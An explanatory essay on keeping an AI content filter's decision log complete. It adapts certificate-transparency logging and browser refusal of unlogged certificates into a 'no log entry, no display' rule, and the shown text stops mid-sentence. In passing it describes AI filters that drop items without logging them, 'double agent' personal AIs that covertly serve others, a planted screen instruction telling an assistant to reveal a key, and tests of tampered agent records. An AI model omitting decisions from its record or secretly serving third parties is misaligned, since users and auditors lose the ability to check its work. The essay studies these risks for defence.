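# Refusing to display unlogged content as a way to keep an AI filter's log complete

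## What a filter log records and how a decision can be missing from it

An AI filter decides on a user's behalf whether to show, alter, hold for later or drop each incoming message, article or post. A filter log records each of these decisions in its own entry, so that the user or an outside auditor can check afterwards what the filter did. Cryptography offers good ways to stop anyone from changing the log unnoticed, but it does much less to ensure that every decision gets an entry. One attempt to fill that gap is a rule called a display condition, which requires the software that displays items to the user to refuse any item that comes without proof that the filter logged it. The idea comes from web browsers, which reject a website's identity certificate when it carries no receipt from a public log.

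Recent evidence on AI persuasion gives people a reason to want a filter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted opinions on policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win cash prizes. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from the volume of information, since the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human message lengths and writing speeds. A program that reads as fast as the AI writes is an obvious thing to put between the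 AI and the person it is trying to persuade, but the experiments did not test any filter.

Whoever controls such a filter also controls a good part of what its user learns. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, a law-journal article about personal AI agents, Whitt (2025) warns that agents without duties of care and loyalty may become "double agents", which claim to represent a person while covertly working for someone else. Even a loyal filter can harm its user if it is badly tuned and mistakes a clinic's letters for fraud. The user cannot see this happen, because a dropped item leaves nothing on the screen. The log is supposed to give the user a record of such items.

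### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is a record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who has kept the hash of a message can therefore check later whether a copy of the message is the same.

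Hashes also let a log refer to an item without storing it. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a filter that protects an AI assistant watching a shared screen, rather than a person reading messages. In its example, the screen shows a support-ticket number, a secret software key, and a sentence telling the assistant to reveal the key. The filter lets the ticket number through, blanks out the key and replaces the sentence with a marker. Its log keeps the actions taken and hashes of the content, but not the key. An entry in a personal filter's log could similarly contain the item's hash, the decision, a stated reason and a time.

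Rosenberg's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* presents the hash chain, the simplest way to bind entries together, as a first building block. The operator hashes the first entry, then hashes that result together with the second entry, and so on through the list. A change to any entry changes every hash after it, so the final hash represents the whole list. But to prove that one entry belongs to the chain, the operator has to provide the chain hash just before it and every entry that follows, which for an early entry in a long log is nearly the entire log.

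A Merkle tree avoids the problem by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains at the top, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification of a newer version of the certificate logs, define the tree precisely. Each entry is hashed with a leading 0, and each pair of hashes with a leading 1, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. Take a filter log with four entries, *e1* to *e4*, where *e3* records that the filter dropped a fundraising appeal. With *H* for the hash function, the tree looks like this:

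```
                  R = H(1, P, Q)
                 /              \
       P = H(1, a, b)        Q = H(1, c, d)
        /        \            /        \
  a = H(0,e1) b = H(0,e2) c = H(0,e3) d = H(0,e4)
```

The operator signs the root *R* together with the number of entries, four. This signed summary commits the operator to all four entries at once. Suppose the user now holds *e3* and the signed summary, and wants to know whether *e3* is really in the log. The operator sends two hashes, *d* and *P*. Those two hashes, with the entry's position in the tree, are the inclusion proof, and the user's software does the rest:

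1. It hashes the entry: *c* = H(0, *e3*).
2. It combines the result with the first hash supplied: *Q* = H(1, *c*, *d*).
3. It combines that with the other: H(1, *P*, *Q*).

If the last result equals the signed *R*, the entry is in the log. If the operator had logged the appeal as "shown", the user's version of *e3* would give a different *c* and therefore a different *Q*, and the last result would not equal *R*. To hide the mismatch, the operator would have to find substitute hashes that lead back to *R*, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. The user does not need to see the other three entries. Proofs stay short as the log grows, with ten hashes enough for a log of 1,000 entries and twenty for a million.

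The check takes little enough work to run every time someone receives something. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds it to a tool that looks up people's encryption keys. The tool receives the proof along with the key and verifies both without contacting the log again. Software that displays messages could do the same with each message.

The operator also has to show that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose the filter adds three entries to a log of four. In the tree that Laurie and colleagues define, the new root is H(1, *R*, *S*), where *R* is the old root and *S* is the hash covering the three new entries. The operator sends *S* as a consistency proof, and anyone who kept *R* can compute H(1, *R*, *S*) and compare the result with the newly signed root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the two would not match.

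All of this works only if someone has remembered *R*. Rosenberg points out that whoever runs a log can add and remove entries at will and recompute the hashes. The usual safeguard is a witness, an outside party that keeps the last summary it accepted, requires a consistency proof before accepting a new one, and then signs the new one. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example of a signed summary, a few lines of text with the log's name, a count of 20,852,163 entries, the root hash, and signatures from the log and one witness.

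On the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, one participant explained that a new witness's first signature is trivial because the witness has no earlier summary to compare with. Later signatures establish that the log has been append-only as far as that witness can see, but they do not rule out a split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different readers. Laurie and colleagues treat this as a real gap in certificate logging, and say that without further mechanisms each log has to count as a trusted third party. Several independent witnesses can close most of the gap by comparing what they have seen, and Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes witnesses working together for this purpose.

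### Intact but incomplete

All of this machinery protects the integrity of existing entries, meaning that they are unchanged since the operator committed to them. It does not ensure completeness, which requires an entry for every decision the filter took. Financial auditors have long used a similar distinction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes from an international auditing standard the distinction between occurrence (the events in the books happened) and completeness (every event that happened is in the books). A log can have perfect integrity and still include decisions the filter never took and omit ones it did.

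In PerceptFence, Negi and Beshane chain their log entries with hashes, and the function that verifies the chain detects entries that someone has modified or reordered. It also accepts an empty list or a log with its last entries cut off, so they say plainly that they claim neither completeness nor protection against a truncated log. The code works correctly in both cases, because an empty list has no links to break and the first part of a valid chain is always a valid chain.

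There is a known way to detect truncation. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences. Its hash-chained log can also be truncated, but its verifier can check the log against a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. If the log has fewer entries than the count, some are missing. This works because the missing entries were once in the log and contributed to the stored hash.

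If the filter never logs a decision, the log's proofs and witnesses cannot reveal the omission. Suppose the filter in the four-entry example made five decisions and logged only four. The root *R* would still be correct for those four entries. Each inclusion proof and the next consistency proof would succeed, and an honest witness would sign, because it compares summaries with one another and has no access to the filter's work. Zhao proves more generally that no seal on entries the audited party itself submits can establish that none is missing.

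In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records kept by harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and write down what it did. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own record, then made it omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified on all 28. They also found gaps that did not come from sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran exactly as released, lost material on 19 of 28 runs in one set. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call the harness could not accept, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. A filter could have the same fault if, for instance, a routine discarded badly formatted messages just before the code that writes log entries.

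*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a log design for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and promises only the integrity of events that reach the recorder. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about systems of many agents, focuses on missing events. It has separate recording components number the events on each channel, so that an omission leaves a gap in the numbering. The separation is essential because if a filter numbers its own entries, a decision it leaves out creates no gap.

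A filter log can therefore mislead its readers in four ways:

- The filter shows an item and writes no entry for it.
- The filter drops an item and writes no entry for it.
- An entry misstates the decision or the reason, for example by giving "duplicate" as the reason for dropping a message the operator disliked.
- The operator shows different versions of the log to different readers.

Witnesses are the remedy for differing versions of the log. False entries have to be checked by someone who can compare them with the facts. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates this check from the checks on the log's operation, and notes that people easily do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. The display condition and the alternatives to it address missing entries, both for items shown and for items dropped.

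### One day, 1,000 items

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 items for its user in one day, shows 880 and drops 120. It logs all 880 shown items but only 90 of the dropped ones, so the day's log has 970 entries instead of 1,000. The operator and independent witnesses all sign the summary of the log.

The user has 880 items on the screen and, with the right software, can find the log entry for each. The user can also read the 90 logged drops and object to any of them. The user can learn about the other 30 dropped items only by luck, such as when a friend asks why there was no answer or an expected bill never arrives. If the filter had instead shown an item without logging it, the user could look for that item's entry and discover that it was missing.

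Each sender knows what it sent but not what happened to it. Suppose one of the 30 unlogged items was a letter from a clinic about an appointment. The clinic hears nothing back, which could mean that the patient ignored the letter, that it got lost on the way, or that the filter dropped it. If senders may search the log, the clinic can look for the letter's hash and find no match, but it would also find no match if the letter had never reached the filter. The sender of one of the 90 logged drops can find an entry with a reason it can dispute. Logging a drop therefore invites complaints that omitting it would avoid, which creates an incentive to leave drops out of the log.

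Every signature and proof in the log would pass an auditor's checks. But the auditor would calculate from the log that the filter dropped 90 of 970 items, or 9.3 percent, when the true figure is 12 percent. The missing items could also hide bias, which is a more serious problem than the wrong rate. If all 30 unlogged items came from one political campaign, the log could show no drops against that campaign, and an auditor looking for political bias would be wrongly reassured.

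Reading a log more carefully is unlikely to reveal that a decision is missing. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each of a set of agent records was a faithful account of the run. One model called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 from which the harness had left out a reply. The other called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, and 8 of the 14 with an omission, so neither could tell the two kinds apart. The samples were small, and the agents were working on software. But a filter log probably gives a reader even fewer clues. An agent's record is a sequence of connected steps, so a missing reply may leave an odd jump, whereas the entries in a filter log concern separate items that may be unrelated. The auditor cannot even put an upper limit on how many entries are missing, because the log could contain the same 970 entries whether 970, 1,000 or 5,000 items arrived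 that day.

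## How browsers came to reject certificates that are not logged

The certificates that browsers check for log receipts are signed files that each tie a domain name, such as a bank's, to a cryptographic key. When someone visits the bank's site, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the secret half of the key. The browser can then set up an encrypted connection that nobody in between can read. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file, and is supposed to check first that whoever requests a certificate controls its domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the authorities they accept.

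Any authority on that list can vouch for any domain. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by Laurie, one of the engineers behind the present system, puts the number of authorities at several hundred. Even if a bank buys all its certificates from one careful authority, browsers will still accept a certificate in the bank's name from a careless authority that the bank has never dealt with. For a long time the bank had no dependable way to find out about such a certificate, because only the authority itself had a full list of what it had signed.

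### The break-in at DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the investigation by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the dates. The intruder entered the outer part of the network on 17 June, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem.

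It had missed at least one certificate, which covered Google's subdomains. Someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August. By then attackers had used it for weeks to place themselves between Google and roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, potentially exposing their traffic and passwords. The figure is a count of internet addresses, which Hoogstraaten and colleagues call a very rough approximation of the number of people.

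DigiNotar could not determine which certificates it had signed. Investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but said their list was not exhaustive. The intruder had full administrative rights on the certificate servers, which generally also stored the log files, and there were signs of tampering. A suspicious log entry was therefore only weak evidence that something had happened, and a lack of such entries did not rule anything out. Several servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, so there may have been other rogue certificates that nobody ever found.

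Nobody could list all of DigiNotar's bad certificates, so browser makers and others had to stop trusting all of its certificates. According to Laurie, the Dutch then could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market, because their government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

### The designers' proposal

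Laurie argues that nobody knows how to build a system that never fails, so although better security at the authorities would help, he looks for a way to catch bad certificates. He judges possible solutions by what Google could put into its Chrome browser. A solution had to allow gradual adoption and work for every site. It could not slow down page loading or require the browser to consult another server first. It should not introduce a new party that everyone simply has to trust, and it should not leave the decision to users, who do not understand certificate warnings.

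Most of the alternatives fail at least one of these tests. With pinning, a site announces in advance which certificates or authorities are right for it, and the browser rejects all others. But a site that loses its key is then unreachable until the announcement expires. Notaries scan the web and record the certificates they find, so a browser can ask whether they have seen a given certificate before. If they haven't, the site may only have renewed its certificate yesterday, and asking takes a separate request that can be slow or fail. Publishing the right certificates in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names, would shift trust to domain registries and registrars, whose security record Laurie considers substantially worse than the authorities'.

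Google's own answer was Certificate Transparency, a set of public append-only logs of certificates, built on the Merkle trees described above. The owner of a domain can look in the logs for certificates they never ordered and ask the authority to revoke them. Logging a certificate does not establish that it is right.

A public log alone would not have hindered the DigiNotar intruder, though, who had no reason to submit anything to it. The opening paragraph of the original specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), sets out the intention that browsers would eventually reject any unlogged certificate, which would in effect force the authorities to log everything they issue. Laurie's article makes the same argument a year later and calls logging combined with refusal "a complete solution", since nobody could then issue a bad certificate without detection. The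 mechanism delivers a little less than that, for reasons that depend on how it works.

### From precertificate to error page

Suppose a small shop orders a certificate for its website. The process that the 2013 specification lays out, and that authorities still follow in outline, goes like this:

1. The authority draws up a precertificate. It has the contents of the planned certificate plus a special marker that makes ordinary software reject it.
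2. The authority signs the precertificate and sends it to several logs. The signature counts as a binding statement of intent, so an authority that signs a precertificate for the wrong party has already misissued, even if no final certificate ever follows.
3. Each log checks that the signature leads back to an authority it recognises, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible for the entry. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a receipt that promises to include the entry within a fixed delay.
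4. The authority places the SCTs inside the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop.
5. When a customer visits, the shop's server sends the certificate. The browser removes the SCTs from it, rebuilds the content that the logs signed, and verifies each signature with the log keys it already has.
6. If there are enough valid SCTs from recognised logs, the page loads. If not, the browser blocks the connection.

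In Chrome, the customer then sees a full-page warning with the code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED, according to Chromium's developer documentation, *Certificate Transparency*. Firefox shows its own error, and transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency in Firefox* points readers to a test site that triggers it by sending no SCT.

The precertificate exists because the receipts (SCTs) go inside the certificate, but a log can only sign a receipt for something it has already received. So the log signs everything except the receipts, and the authority adds those afterwards. An authority can skip this step by leaving the receipts out of the certificate, but then the shop's server has to send them separately while it sets up the connection. Few servers support this, so the receipts are normally inside the certificate.

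Each receipt (SCT) is valid for only one certificate, so an authority cannot log a harmless certificate and attach the receipt to a harmful one. The match has to be exact. Early in 2018, in a discussion under a notice from the Chrome team, an employee of the authority GlobalSign reported that some of its SCTs were invalid because its software had sometimes put the domain names or other fields in a different order in the final certificate than in the precertificate.

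The browser only verifies a few signatures, without contacting the log or computing a path through a Merkle tree. The designers first planned to put a full inclusion proof in each certificate, but a log must synchronise its copies before it can produce one, and the certificate authorities would not accept the delay. A newer version of the protocol, whose tree definition appears above, was meant to replace the 2013 design but never did. Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring company, blames this partly on the newer version's incompatibility with everything already in use (*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, agwa.name, 2025).

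### How many receipts a certificate needs

Firefox and Chrome have nearly the same requirements. When the receipts (SCTs) are inside the certificate, Firefox requires two if the certificate is valid for 180 days or less and three if it is valid for longer, according to Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency*. Each receipt must come from a different log, and the logs must have at least two different operators between them. At least one of the logs must be in good standing when the browser checks the certificate, but the others may have retired since they issued their receipts.

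Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets the same numbers as Mozilla's policy and also requires two operators. Mozilla derives its list of logs from Google's. When a server sends the receipts separately from the certificate, both browsers require two SCTs from different operators, with one small difference in delivery. Chrome stopped accepting receipts inside a signed statement that the certificate is still valid with version 148, while Mozilla's page still lists that older route.

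Both browsers therefore accept a 90-day certificate with receipts from two logs, unless one company runs both logs. They reject a one-year certificate that has only those two receipts.

The designers required receipts from more than one log for two reasons. First, browsers stop trusting a log that misbehaves, and a certificate that relied on that log alone would stop working through no fault of the site. Second, an attacker who wants to use a bad certificate and keep it out of public view needs the authority's help or its stolen key, and also the help of every log that supplies a receipt. Each additional log makes that harder. But extra receipts enlarge every connection and slow issuance. In 2014 Laurie was considering up to five logs for certificates that lasted more than 39 months. By the end of 2025 the longest permitted lifetime was 398 days, so the high end of that scale no longer applies.

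### From some certificates to all of them

Browsers introduced the refusal in stages. From 1 January 2015, Chrome required logging for Extended Validation certificates, a premium type for which the authority also verifies the organisation behind the site. According to an older edition of the browser's documentation, Google's *Certificate Transparency*, an unlogged Extended Validation certificate lost its special status in Chrome, but the site still worked and visitors saw no warning. Authorities that issued more than 94 percent of certificates had already agreed to include receipts in their Extended Validation certificates.

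Even this limited rule soon helped expose a misissued precertificate. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an Extended Validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Google found it in the logs and disclosed it on 18 September in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec said the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that any user had been at risk.

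Symantec's report on the matter disclosed 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec carried out another audit and on 12 October announced a further 164 certificates over 76 domains, along with 2,458 certificates for domains that had never been registered. Most of these additional certificates were probably harmless, and Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which traces the practice back to 2009, points out that test certificates for unregistered domains did not break the industry's rules until April 2014. But Symantec, a large authority, had found less than 1 percent of the eventual total when it first searched its own records for improper certificates.

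Google responded by extending the logging requirement to every certificate Symantec issued. From 1 June 2016, Chrome might reject any new Symantec certificate that lacked proper receipts. Sleevi argued that the existing rule had covered too little. If Symantec had also been logging its ordinary certificates, outsiders would have seen far more of the problem, and perhaps sooner.

The Chrome team announced in October 2016 that it wanted the same rule for every authority. The original target was October 2017, but Sleevi (2017) moved it to April 2018 in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. The team hoped the extra six months would help it protect users of other browsers as well, address log operators' concerns and so encourage sturdier logs, give server developers more time, and make sure that companies had the controls they needed to manage their own certificates. In the final notice to the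 authorities, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, O'Brien (2018) applied the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Older certificates were exempt until they expired, so no site had to replace a working certificate in a hurry. Chrome began refusing certificates that broke the rule with the release of Chrome 68 on 24 July 2018, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a notice to US government agencies.

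Apple's Safari followed in October 2018. Mozilla first turned the rule on in two test editions of Firefox. On 4 February 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced that version 135 applied it for everyone on desktop computers. By then site owners had to do almost nothing, and Keeler told them that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox as well.

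### Why refusal makes authorities log

An authority still decides which certificates to submit to the logs, but it has no control over which ones browsers accept, and its customers pay for certificates that browsers accept. If it skips the logs, visitors to a customer's site see a full-page warning, and the customer loses business and complains. Chromium's documentation advises owners of affected sites to contact their authority's sales or support team and ask for a replacement. The 2013 specification also lets anyone submit a certificate to a log, so a site owner can do it if the authority has not, provided the site's server can send the receipts separately from the certificate.

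Browser makers enforce the logging requirement differently from most of their rules for certificate authorities. Ordinarily, an authority that breaks a rule must publish a report, answer questions from the public and record the failure in its next audit. If it keeps failing, browsers may drop it from their lists of trusted authorities. That process depends on somebody noticing the violation, whereas browsers reject an unlogged certificate automatically. Google does not treat issuing an unlogged certificate as a breach of its rules.

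Over about a week in late 2025, Ayer found 16 authorities that had issued certificates which some or all of the main browsers rejected. None of them seems to have been hiding anything. Most had submitted their precertificates to new logs that some browsers did not recognise yet, and at least two had copied a receipt incorrectly. A reader of his post said that a relative's business website, hosted by GoDaddy, had started to show security warnings in Safari. The browsers' refusal exposed the mistakes quickly, but it caused problems for the people who had bought the certificates. The authorities were slower to fix the mistakes, and only five of the 16 had repaired their systems a week after Ayer first published his findings.

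The logging requirement also applies to criminals with stolen signing keys. The DigiNotar intruder could still sign a certificate for Google today, but to use it against somebody with an up-to-date browser, the intruder would need receipts from logs with at least two different operators. Unless those operators were accomplices, the certificate would appear in public within the logs' fixed delay, often a day, and Google could find it there if it was watching. In 2011 the public discovery came seven weeks after the first rogue certificate. In 2015 Google took four days to discover Symantec's test by the same route, but the times are not a fair comparison because Symantec's staff had no wish to hide the test.

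### What the rule guarantees

Every certificate that an enforcing browser accepts under the rule carries the required receipts. It helps to separate four sets of certificates. Let *I* be all those that authorities have issued, *L* those with an entry in the logs, *R* those with enough valid receipts, and *A* those that an enforcing browser accepts. The browser's check ensures that *A* lies within *R*. If the logs keep their promises, *R* lies within *L*, and therefore:

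*A* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *L*

Completeness in the auditor's sense means *I* ⊆ *L*, with an entry for every certificate ever issued. No browser check can establish that, because a browser examines only the certificates that servers present to it. An authority could sign a thousand certificates and log none of them, and browsers would not detect the omission if no server ever presented them. The hope in the 2013 specification that refusal would force authorities to log all their certificates is therefore too strong if taken literally, since refusal forces them to log only the certificates that have to work in browsers.

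Some companies have good reason to leave certificates unlogged, because a log entry makes the domain name public and they may not want to reveal the names of their internal systems. Such a company can ask its certificate authority not to log a certificate. Browsers will reject that certificate by default, so the company must configure its own machines to accept it.

The missing entries do not matter for protecting people who use enforcing browsers, because a fraudulent certificate does harm when software accepts an impostor as the real site, and these browsers reject unlogged certificates. People who use other software do not get this protection. Many programs besides the main browsers rely on certificates, and even products built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, come with the check switched off unless their makers enable it. Laurie expected the browsers that check to give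 the rest a kind of herd immunity. That is plausible for a certificate on a public website, which needs receipts anyway because it has to work for every visitor. It is much less plausible when an attacker can choose victims by the software they use, because a program that does not check for receipts will still accept an unlogged certificate.

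## Applying the rule to a filter: no log entry, no display

The browser's rule carries over to a personal filter if the display client, the software that puts items on the screen, refuses to show any item without a log entry. No published protocol seems to apply the rule to an AI content filter, so this version is extrapolated from certificate logs, records of AI agents and older computing practice. It assumes favourable conditions, namely that someone other than the filter's operator runs the log and that the user can rely on the display client to check for entries. Who controls the client in practice and what it should do when the log is down are separate problems.

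### From arrival to screen

Suppose a clinic writes to move an appointment, and the filter shortens the letter before showing it. Call the letter as it arrived *x* and the text for the screen *y*. The protocol then has six steps:

1. The filter decides what to do with *x*. If it alters the letter, it produces *y*. If it shows the letter unchanged, *y* is the same as *x*.
2. The filter writes a log entry *e* containing the hash H(*x*), the hash H(*y*), the decision, the version of the policy it applied, the user it acted for and the time.
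3. The log accepts *e* and returns a receipt.
4. The filter passes *y*, *e* and the receipt to the display client.
5. The client hashes *y* itself and compares the result with the second hash in *e*. It also checks that the entry is for this user, that the decision was to show or alter, and that the receipt is valid for *e* and comes from a log it recognises.
6. If all the checks succeed, the client shows *y*. If any check fails, it refuses, and tells the user that it has refused something.

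The client computes the hash itself because the filter could otherwise attach a genuine log entry to a different text. The client should also record which entries it has already used. If it doesn't, the filter could log a fundraising appeal once and show it every evening for a month with the same valid receipt, leaving one log entry for about thirty displays.

The receipt can be a signed promise, like the SCTs that browsers accept, or an inclusion proof with a witnessed summary of the log. Certificate authorities would not wait for inclusion proofs, but most letters and articles can be delayed a few seconds, so the client can usually require the proof, which is stronger. Live chat might have to rely on signed promises.

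The policy version identifies the rules and the AI model behind a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which sets out what a record of an AI agent's action should contain, lists policy and model versions among the things an auditor needs to see. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design for approving agents' actions in which the policy always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an outsider can confirm a decision by rerunning the policy on the recorded inputs. A filter that relies on a language model may not give the same answer twice, so rerunning it would show how it tends to treat such letters but could not confirm what it did with this one.

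The AI agent design most similar to this protocol is probably the one in *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025). A wrapper hashes the input and output of every external call an agent makes, such as a database query or file edit, and a separate verifier signs the record. The verifier rejects any action the agent attempts without this attestation. Similarly, the display condition keeps content without a log entry off the screen. But the wrapper produces a record only when the agent makes an external call, and a filter can drop a letter without making such a call.

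### Why the entry needs both versions

Suppose the clinic's letter moves the appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and tells the patient not to eat beforehand. The filter shows only "Your clinic appointment is now on Thursday." The patient eats breakfast, and the clinic sends them home.

If the entry contained only H(*x*), the client could not connect the text on the screen to the log, so the filter could log the clinic's letter correctly and still display a notice that the clinic had cancelled the appointment. If the entry contained only H(*y*), the client could check the displayed text, but nobody could use the log to show what the filter had made it from. The patient could prove what had been on the screen, but not that the filter had left out the instruction. With both hashes in the entry, anyone who has the letter and the summary can hash both and show that the filter turned one into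 the other.

An auditor could not fill the gap by regenerating the summary from the original. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a definition of a trustworthy agent record in which each entry binds the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time of the action, and the action's place in the sequence. The guarantee covers what the system logged at that time and does not depend on rerunning the agent, whose outputs may differ between runs.

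The client can verify H(*y*) because it has *y*, but it has to trust the filter that H(*x*) is the hash of what arrived. If the filter also passes on the original, the client can check H(*x*) too and offer the user a button to read the full letter. Even then, the filter might have invented an "original" to match its summary. To detect that, someone has to compare the log entry with the clinic's own copy.

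A plain hash also reveals short messages. Anyone who can read the log can hash "Yes" and "No" and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to hash the item with a random number that stays out of the log, but the clinic would then need that number to find the entry for its letter.

If a filter condenses forty newsletters into a one-paragraph digest, the log entry has to contain a hash of each newsletter as well as one of the digest. If the filter ignores three newsletters and lists only the other 37, the client still receives a digest with a valid receipt, so the display rule doesn't catch the three omissions, just as it doesn't catch any other unlogged drop.

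### Holding output until the record is safe

Computer scientists worked on a similar rule long before certificate logs existed, to protect against crashes rather than dishonesty. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has handed out. If the bank's computer crashes just after a payment and restarts from an older saved state, it may have no record of the payment. So before the cash comes out, the system must make sure it can restore the state in which it ordered the payment. This is the output commit problem, which the survey credits to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

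The simplest solution is to make a program wait until its record is in safe storage, which can be very slow. *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to avoid most of the waiting. Its file system, xsyncfs, lets a program continue as soon as it has changed a file, but marks the program as dependent on a change that is not yet on the disk. Any program that a marked program communicates with is marked too. If a marked program sends something to the screen or the network, the operating system holds the output until the change is on the disk, so the user never sees a result that a power cut could still undo.

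In tests that made heavy use of the disk, xsyncfs came within 7 percent of the performance of a standard file system that saved changes later and gave no such guarantee. It was up to about a hundred times faster than the same file system when programs had to wait for every save. The delay before output appeared was typically too short for a person to notice. A filter could use the same technique, judging new items while it waits for earlier receipts and delaying only the display. The slowdown from logging is therefore a weak objection to the display condition, at least if the log responds quickly.

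But xsyncfs can skip saving changes that never lead to output, which would be a serious flaw in a filter log. When a program tries to produce output, xsyncfs immediately saves the changes that output depends on. Otherwise it saves every five seconds, to limit how much work a crash could destroy. If a program creates a temporary file and deletes it before the next save, the file's contents never reach the disk. Nightingale and colleagues consider this a benefit, since it saves work and nobody outside the computer could have seen the file. However, dropping a letter also produces no output, so a filter log that worked this way could lose the record of a letter that its sender, and perhaps its intended reader, wanted to be seen.

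### WAICT and the problem of missing proofs

The closest current design protects the code of web applications. When someone uses an encrypted messenger in a browser, the messenger's server supplies the program. A dishonest or hijacked server could send one user a version that leaks their messages, with little risk of detection. Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT), a joint effort by browser makers, the internet company Cloudflare and developers of encrypted communication, would make browsers reject the program unless the site had logged its code publicly.

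Rosenberg described the design for Cloudflare in October 2025. A site lists the hashes of its files in a manifest and puts the manifest's hash in an append-only log. When someone visits, the site sends the manifest with an inclusion proof and signatures from witnesses. The browser verifies both, then compares the files it receives with the manifest. The manifest has to cover everything that could change what the site does, because a page can stay the same while a script it loads changes. Similarly, a filter log would need to cover the pictures in a newsletter that loads them from the sender's server. Otherwise the sender could replace them after the filter had logged the text.

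WAICT is still experimental. In May 2026, Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* presented an early prototype that testers could switch on in Nightly, a test edition of Firefox. Mozilla describes two modes in the comments to its test code. In "enforce" mode, the browser blocks files that fail the check. In "report" mode, it loads them anyway and only reports the failure, so only "enforce" corresponds to a display condition.

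An attacker who takes over a protected site has an easy way around the basic design, which is to stop sending proofs. The browser might then treat the site like the millions of ordinary sites that never took part. Part of the answer is memory, since a site can tell the browser how long to keep enforcing the rule after a visit. But that does not help people who have never visited the site before. Rosenberg's design therefore adds three things:

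- **A preload list.** Browsers come with a list of the sites that have enrolled. If a site on the list sends no proof, the browser does not assume that the site has left.
- **Proofs of non-inclusion.** A site that has left must prove it. The service that keeps the register of enrolled sites arranges them in a tree, in which a site's name determines its place. It can show that a site is absent by showing that its place is empty in a newer version of the tree than the one behind the browser's list.
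- **Tombstones.** An attacker could withdraw a site, serve malicious code for an hour and enrol the site again. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the service replaces a withdrawn site's entry with a marker that records when the withdrawal happened. The marker stays for some time, and witnesses make sure that nobody changes its date.

The tombstone lets the site's owner discover a withdrawal, but perhaps only after the attack. Rosenberg therefore suggests that browsers wait, for example, 24 hours before accepting a withdrawal. During that time, the attacker would have to serve logged code or leave the site broken.

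The project still aims mainly to expose attacks rather than stop them. Rosenberg and his co-presenters put "Detection, not prevention!" on a slide at a 2026 cryptography conference. WEBCAT, a related extension from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, prioritizes stopping unapproved code from running. Mozilla already offers it to Firefox users, and version 3.0.0 is dated 29 September 2026.

A display client would need similar protection against an operator who announces that the filter no longer keeps a log. With one user and one filter, the client can require receipts from the day the user installs it. A client that also shows items from unfiltered sources would also need a list of the sources that must supply receipts, so that a filter could not avoid the rule by presenting its output as unfiltered. In both cases, turning off the requirement should leave a dated record and take effect only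 after a delay.

### The day with 1,000 items, under the display condition

Under the display condition, the client on the day with 1,000 arrivals shows 880 items only if all 880 have entries. The filter can no longer show an item and leave it out of the log, which is a real improvement. But its treatment of the 120 drops makes no difference to the client:
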